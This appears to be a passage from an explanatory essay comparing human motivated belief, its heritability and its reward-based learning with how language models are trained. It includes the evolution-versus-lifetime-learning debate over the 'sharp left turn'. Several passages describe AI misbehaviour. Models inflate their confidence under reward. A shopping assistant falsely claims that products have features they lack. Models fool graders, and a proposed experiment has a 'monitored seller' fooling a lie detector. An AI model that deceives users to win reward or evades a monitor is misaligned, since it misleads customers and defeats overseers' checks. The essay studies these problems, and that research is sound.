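| Threats and assigned goals | Judgments that lean towards the welcome answer | Seconds of relief, sometimes money | None, and no reliable growth with practice | Belief-based utility, though higher stakes changed little |
| Cheats and persuaders | Too high a predicted score, or too much faith in one's own side | An undeserved score, or a prize for persuading | None, and experienced debaters were less biased | None clearly |
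| The unopened tax bill | Too little attention to unpleasant evidence | Escape from distress | Only in a simulation | Reinforced thinking |
| Language models | Inflated confidence and grades, and some wrong answers | A score that engineers chose | Yes | Reinforced thinking, with a score in place of feelings |

The nearest thing to such an experiment in people is Schafer and Murphy's from 1943, which other psychologists couldn't reliably repeat.

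Most of these distortions lasted because nothing corrected them in time. Liu's students lost most of their inflated confidence after one exact score, and people who counted all the dots showed no significant bias. Tan's arithmetic model did much better when researchers corrected its undeserved rewards. But someone who refuses the Huntington's test can be wrong for years without finding out.

The symbol players are an exception. Unequal learning rates can keep an expectation wrong no matter how much feedback arrives, whereas a belief held only because it feels good should give way to clear evidence. So the seven human cases probably don't have a single cause.

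The human biases also appeared within minutes, while Tan's model went through hundreds of thousands of problems. People must have arrived already inclined to favour whatever suited them, and the researchers mostly changed what that was. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux mention that people in earlier studies were unaware of their lopsided updating, which would be true whether it was an old habit or an inborn tendency.

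### Whether people inherit the bias

Twin studies are the usual way to separate genes from experience. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If identical twins' scores on a test correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.30, genes account for 20% of the differences between people. The twins' shared home accounts for another 20%, which is the rest of the identical twins' correlation. The remaining 60% comes from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error. This assumes that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins do.

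Vellani, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation*, gave a 40-event version of the belief update task to 184 identical and 80 fraternal twin pairs. Genes explained about 13% of the differences in how far people moved their estimates towards the base rates, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 28%. The study had only about a 14% chance of detecting a genetic effect on this measure, according to a standard formula that wasn't designed for tasks with many trials.

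The estimate also depends heavily on the method. The simple formula gives 44% when applied to the correlations Vellani and colleagues report (0.32 and 0.10). That can't be right, because genes can't explain more than the identical twins' correlation. The 13% comes from a fuller model, which adjusted for other measures differently.

The main limitation is that the 13% combines good and bad news. Someone who moves 10 points after good news and 4 after bad has the same average update as someone who does the reverse, so a twin study of average updates can't show whether people inherit the asymmetry. Testing that would require analyzing the two kinds of news separately, and probably many more twins.

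Genes explained somewhat more of the variation in people's first estimates, about 27%, and about 35% of the variation in how bad they thought the events were. Part of the 27% could come from accurate estimates, since identical twins have similar risks of many diseases. But Vellani and colleagues also found that first estimates were 19% heritable for events with no known genetic basis. People may therefore inherit some of their gloom or cheerfulness about the future, even if they learn how to handle news about it.

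Studies of overconfidence give similar figures. Dooley, Kettlewell and Tymula (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, had 1,120 Australian twins solve ten puzzles, then guess their score and their rank among the other twins. On average, they underestimated their score by about half a point but ranked themselves about 13 places too high out of 100. Genes explained about 19% of the differences in how far people overestimated their score, and about 17% for their rank. Nearly all the rest came from experiences the twins didn't share, or from noise.

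In *Heritability of Overconfidence*, Cesarini et al. (2009) studied 460 pairs of Swedish twins and estimated the heritability of overrating one's rank at 16% to 34%, depending on whether they adjusted for ability. Another twin study, *Genetic and environmental factors of non-ability-based confidence*, reports 9% to 28%.

Dooley and colleagues found that genes associated with overrating one's rank were also associated with *underrating* one's score. If people inherited a general tendency to flatter themselves, the same genes should raise both guesses, so the finding doesn't support such a tendency. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the researchers warn against making too much of it.

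### Why low heritability doesn't mean learned

It's tempting to conclude that if genes explain 15% of overconfidence, people must learn the other 85%. But heritability only concerns *differences* between people:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences ÷ total variation

Almost everyone is born with ten fingers, and many adults who have fewer lost them in accidents. Genes therefore explain little of the variation in how many fingers adults have, but this doesn't show that having ten fingers is learned.

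A biased learning rule could work the same way. Suppose genes that everyone shares make every human brain start out giving bad news 70% of the weight it gives good news. Experience then pushes some people up to 80% and others down to 60%. The heritability is zero because the differences between people come entirely from experience, even though the average bias is inborn.

Measurement error also lowers heritability. If half of the variation in a test score is noise, a heritability of 13% means genes account for 26% of the other half. Belief update scores are presumably quite noisy, because people give rough guesses about unfamiliar risks.

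A high heritability figure wouldn't prove that the bias was inborn either. Genes might make someone quick at puzzles, which brings praise from teachers, and years of praise might teach her to expect success at everything. In a twin study, her confidence would count as genetic even though she learned it from rewards.

It is unclear whether the bias is a universal human trait, like having ten fingers. Among 604 people in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025), 47% updated more after good news, 33% updated more after bad news and 20% updated equally after both. A test this noisy would produce a similar split even if everyone had the same slight bias, so the split doesn't show that many people lack it. The animal evidence is more suggestive. *Some cognitive biases would contaminate even our simplest mental mechanisms* (2022), a summary of Palminteri and Lebreton's review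 by the Paris university ENS, raises the possibility that the bias in reward learning arose in a common ancestor long before humans.

Twin studies therefore don't show where the average bias comes from. They do make it unlikely that genes fully determine how biased each person is, so learning could have a large effect.

### The three processes side by side

If people learn even part of their motivated belief from reward, it matters whether AI training is more like that learning or more like genetic selection.

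| | Genetic selection | Lifetime reward learning | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it modifies | The mix of genes in a population | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
| How directly credit reaches a belief | Hardly at all, through one total per life | Roughly, through whatever the brain was doing just before the reward | Precisely for each word in pretraining, more roughly in reward training |
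| How often feedback arrives | Once a generation | Often within seconds | At every training step |
| Who sets the reward | Nobody | Mostly inherited brain circuits, partly other people | Engineers, often through another model |
| Is accurate prediction trained separately? | No | Yes, all through life | Yes, mostly beforehand |
| When deceiving others pays | When it leads to more offspring | When it brings approval, money or relief | When it fools the grader |

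Credit for a belief is far easier to assign through felt reward than through natural selection. The relief Ellen feels on closing her inbox takes about a second. Suppose, though, that her false belief about her biology class reduced the number of children she could expect to have by 1%, from 2 to 1.98. Family size varies for other reasons by about 1.5 children either way, so an observer would have to compare roughly 90,000 people who had the belief with 90,000 who didn't to detect the effect reliably. Selection can respond to effects this small over many generations, but only if some gene affects the belief.

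Gradient training assigns credit even more finely than a brain does, at least in pretraining. A text of 500 words gives the model about 500 errors to learn from. In reward training, a response of 500 words may get a single score. Learning from a single score is closer to Ellen's situation, where relief strengthens whatever came just before it, whether or not it was sensible.

The three processes differ in who sets the reward, which matters for safety. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex and hippocampus, can learn almost anything. A mostly hard-wired steering subsystem supplies the goals and rewards that shape what the learning subsystem learns. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* predicts that engineers building a brain-like AI would copy something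 like the learning subsystem but write their own rewards, since an AI doesn't need, for example, an instinctive reaction to big hairy spiders. So if engineers noticed that they were rewarding a machine for comforting beliefs, they could change the reward.

### The argument for lifetime learning

Much of the published debate about these analogies concerns a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly grow so much that the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who fear this often point to evolution. Selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans became clever enough to invent contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise pursue a different goal.

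Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that this compares training with the wrong process. A brain that updates itself twice a second, a rate Pope considers conservative, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution takes one step in that time, and nearly everything each brain has learned is lost when it dies. The equivalent in AI would be to train a model for a billion steps, delete it, slightly adjust the code and start again, which no sensible developer would do.

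Pope describes evolution as a two-level optimizer that shapes a person's thoughts only through her genes. Gradient training acts directly on a network's "thoughts", as learning within a lifetime acts on a person's.

Pope also rejects the idea that humans were "trained" on the savannah and then "deployed" in modern cities. People learn all their lives, from rewards and from errors in what they expected to see and hear, so a modern person is a fresh training run in a new environment. Martin grew up with letters, telephones and deadlines. On this view, he leaves his tax letters unopened because his brain learned to avoid envelopes after they brought him distress, not because an ancient adaptation is misfiring.

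In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Alex Turner and Pope give a broader theory of how this works. They think human values consist of "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. Suppose someone tells a joke and their friend smiles. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke or to spend time with the friend. Over many such events, the person comes to value friendship.

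The same process could strengthen bad thinking. Ellen might come to value her image as a good student and protect it from her quiz results. But shard theory is a theory of values, and a thought can become more frequent without becoming more convincing. Ellen could repeat a reassuring sentence many times a day and still not believe it.

Pope adds that humans partly avoided starting again each generation by passing on knowledge through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn gets through, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. This matters for motivated belief because culture can pass on comforting falsehoods too. A child who grows up hearing that her family never gets ill might believe it without having inherited the belief or been rewarded for it. Language models learn from the same kind of cultural material in pretraining.

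### Replies to the argument

One reply is that reward itself is a product of evolution. A baby doesn't learn to find pain unpleasant, for example. If selection built the system that makes some beliefs comforting and others frightening, then it also had a large part in whatever people learn from that system. Martin's dread of the tax office may draw on circuits that evolved to respond to physical threats.

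That's true, but it doesn't make selection the better comparison for gradient training. The engineers' reward function takes the place of the inherited reward system, and the training run takes the place of the lifetime. The reply does show that a language model with different rewards could learn very different distortions, even if it learned exactly as a brain does. People's beliefs about illness and status are little help in predicting what a network would "prefer" to believe after training on arithmetic.

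Selection may also limit how far a lifetime of learning can go wrong, since someone who learned to feel calm about every danger wouldn't live long. Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that a slow but unbiased process can check a faster one that might be arbitrarily biased. Gwern's examples include companies, which can plan badly for years until the market bankrupts them, and pain, which is hard to reason away. A model that grades itself has no such check unless engineers provide one, for instance by verifying some of its answers.

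Brains also may not learn by gradients. A training program finds a gradient by working backwards from the output to calculate how each weight affected the score, and it isn't clear that neurons could do this. *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, an online discussion, mentions one alternative, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection between two neurons strengthens if one fires just before the other. It also suggests that evolution, though a simple process, may have produced very complicated learning rules. If so, the simplicity of gradient descent wouldn't guarantee that it learns the way people do.

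This difference may not matter much for reinforced thinking. The hypothesis requires only that acts followed by reward become more common, and a noisy rule that strengthens recently active connections can achieve that. The difference matters a great deal for the biased learning rule, because basic gradient training from rewards treats scores above and below the average alike and so has no counterpart to a brain that discounts disappointments. Engineers could add such a bias, and according to ENS, Palminteri and Lebreton's results suggest that doing so might even improve AI algorithms. But if people's optimism comes from an inborn bias of this kind, the human evidence gives little reason to expect the same optimism in a trained network.

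The remaining reply is that selection and training are both outer processes that shape a learner, whatever their other differences. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a version of this argument in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope had argued that once we understand why human abilities took off, and see that AI training lacks that cause, we have nothing more to learn from evolution about the subject. Mowshowitz calls this quite a leap. By that standard, people would have to reject nearly every historical comparison, since some mechanism always differs.

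Pope's essay compared evolution to a carmaker run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing about the safety of their own cars from these explosions. A reply in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Response* insists that this was the point of the example, in which two situations look alike but have completely different causes.

Both sides have a point, and for self-deception the best way to decide between them is to ask what each mechanism requires. Trivers's mechanism requires that liars give themselves away, that sincere believers escape suspicion, and that escaping suspicion brings some advantage. The evolutionary case is relevant to an AI system if its training has those features, even though no genes are involved. Otherwise, the fact that selection is also an "outer process" adds very little to the comparison.

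In at least one setup, gradient training shaped how a system learns, as evolution shaped how brains learn. Schubert's small networks learned over many games to play well, and afterwards they learned about each new pair of slot machines without any change to their weights. If their apparent bias towards good news is real, they acquired a biased learning rule because it earned more reward. A large language model that learns from a long prompt may be similar. So the right analogy depends partly on whether the distortion is in what the weights store or in how the trained model handles new information.

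### Byrnes's position and the recent exchanges

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training, but is more worried about the outcome. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) replaces evolution with a fictional designer, Ev, who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted humans to have many descendants. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tested the design in Africa, saw that it worked, and left.

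When she returns in 2025, people are drinking Coca-Cola, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed, and exploring video games instead of the countryside. They still have the drives she gave them, but they have learned and built so much that those drives now lead to behaviour she couldn't have predicted.

Motivated belief fits this story well. Relief makes sense as a reward for escaping a predator, and in Ev's Africa people usually felt it when they got away from something dangerous. Martin can get the same feeling by putting an envelope in a drawer, and Ev would have had to foresee envelopes to prevent this. Similarly, an engineer who rewards a model for satisfied users may not have thought of every way to satisfy them.

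However, engineers can watch their AI systems, whereas Ev was absent for 100,000 years. *A lens on the sharp left turn*, which compares Pope's argument with Byrnes's, treats the degree of supervision as the important variable. Byrnes accepts that supervision is an advantage but doubts that it will last, because companies will want AI systems that work things out for themselves, and humans may not be able to follow what those systems discover.

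Byrnes argues that mathematicians can make progress without experiments or a computer to check their proofs, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes calls this ability discernment and compares it to an internal loss function. It lets a mind improve without outside feedback, but it also leaves room for self-deception, because the mind is judging its own ideas. If comfort influences those judgments at all, false ideas will pass, and later ideas will build on them. An imagined cynic in Byrnes's essay argues that philosophy, economics and military strategy have made little progress except where ideas could be tested against reality. Byrnes considers this exaggerated but grants that there is some truth in it.

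The argument over the evolution analogy revived after Yudkowsky and Soares used the analogy in their 2025 book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the AI company Mechanize, criticizes the book for offering no theory that data could refute. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing training to dog breeding, because breeders choose the traits they want, while nobody chooses in natural selection. This comparison captures the engineers' role, and it fits especially well when a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one users like best. But breeders can't adjust a single habit by changing a dog's brain directly, whereas gradient training directly changes a model's parameters.

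*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post whose comments date from 2026, argues that all such comparisons are out of date because there are now trained AI systems to study. There was some excuse for reasoning from evolution in 2005, but doing so now is like estimating a war's casualties from the average for wars in general when there are reports from the war itself. The post also points out that selection produces a genome, whereas training produces the AI itself. It's hardly surprising that a genome can't specify a brain that cares about an idea as abstract as genetic fitness.

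One commenter replied that evolution was only an example of the more general claim that when a process finds a system that scores well, the score alone doesn't show *how* the system does it. Another thought that the brain's reward circuits and the values people learn from them make a better comparison, because brains and language models both start with largely random connections, learn from prediction as well as reward, and take in a lot of language. But this commenter would trust experiments on language models more than either analogy.

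That seems right where the experiments exist. The general claim also applies to motivated belief, because Damani's model scored nearly the same for correctness under two rewards, while its stated confidence was accurate under one and far too high under the other. But in *The Standard Analogy*, an imagined dialogue about the same dispute, the character Simplicia replies that engineers train systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. Damani's results also support her, because the model learned to state its confidence accurately when the reward included that.

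### Pretraining and reward training

Pope describes people as learning from both rewards and sensory errors, which suggests that the two stages of a language model's training resemble different kinds of human learning. Pretraining resembles the way Martin's brain learns what envelopes look like, which doesn't depend on what he wants. Reward training resembles the way he learns to leave them closed.

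In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions and a gradient update then fixes them. In pretraining, though, the model's predictions are checked against text, so it learns people's motivated beliefs along with the facts, but it gets no reason of its own to favour pleasant beliefs.

Reward training can provide such a reason, and its timing makes the problem worse. A person's senses keep correcting her beliefs while she pursues rewards, but a language model does most of its predictive learning before reward training begins. If graders then reward it for saying that a product has some feature, the reward won't necessarily correct it when the product lacks that feature. Engineers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which helps preserve what it learned but is a weaker safeguard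 than new evidence.

In the 2025 comments on Byrnes's *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes and a reader disagreed about how much of a model's training consists of reward. The reader argued that developers mostly train language models to understand the world and follow instructions. Byrnes largely agreed, but thought this was less true of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1, which practise on problems with checkable answers. The reader replied that even these models were trained mostly on prediction, with a little reward, but also thought that rewarding a model's whole chain of reasoning makes the chain a less faithful account of how the model reaches its answers.

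The relative amounts of prediction and reward training may matter less than they seem to. Liang's shopping assistant had learned from a vast amount of text, and a comparatively short period of human feedback made it claim far more often that products had features they lacked. Its internal estimates of what was true changed much less. This roughly fits the comparison with a human lifetime, with prediction supplying the knowledge and reward shaping how it is used.

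### What each analogy predicts

If Trivers's account of selection is the right guide, self-deception should appear in AI systems mainly when a lie detector affects the reward. If the grader can't detect lies, a model can get the reward by lying, without deceiving itself.

The reinforced-thinking account predicts that reward will strengthen whatever computations came before it, including one-sided searches and weak excuses, even when a model works alone with no audience. The distortion should follow the reward closely, so two copies of a model trained with opposite rewards should acquire opposite biases, and those biases should fade if engineers start rewarding accuracy. Well-practised predictions should change last, since the model has learned them from so many examples.

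These predictions aren't mutually exclusive, because a model that learned to believe its own sales talk under a lie detector would also have learned it through reward. But researchers could find out which conditions are enough to produce this belief by training four copies of a model that can estimate from product data whether a feature is present.

| Copy | What earns the reward | Lie detector during training? |
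|---|---|---|
| Open seller | Convincing a customer that the feature is present | No |
| Monitored seller | Convincing a customer that the feature is present | Yes, with a penalty for apparent lies |
| Private optimist | Concluding, with no customer, that the feature is present | No |
| Control | Estimating accurately whether the feature is present | No |

Afterwards, all four copies would estimate the same facts about new products and be rewarded only for accuracy. A new method of reading their internal states would be needed, because the monitored seller might have learned to fool the old detector without changing its beliefs. If only the monitored seller's internal estimates had shifted, Trivers's conditions would explain the shift. If the private optimist's had shifted too, reward would be enough to distort a model's beliefs even with nobody to deceive. If both had kept accurate internal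 estimates while reporting something else, they would have learned from reward to say convenient things without believing them.
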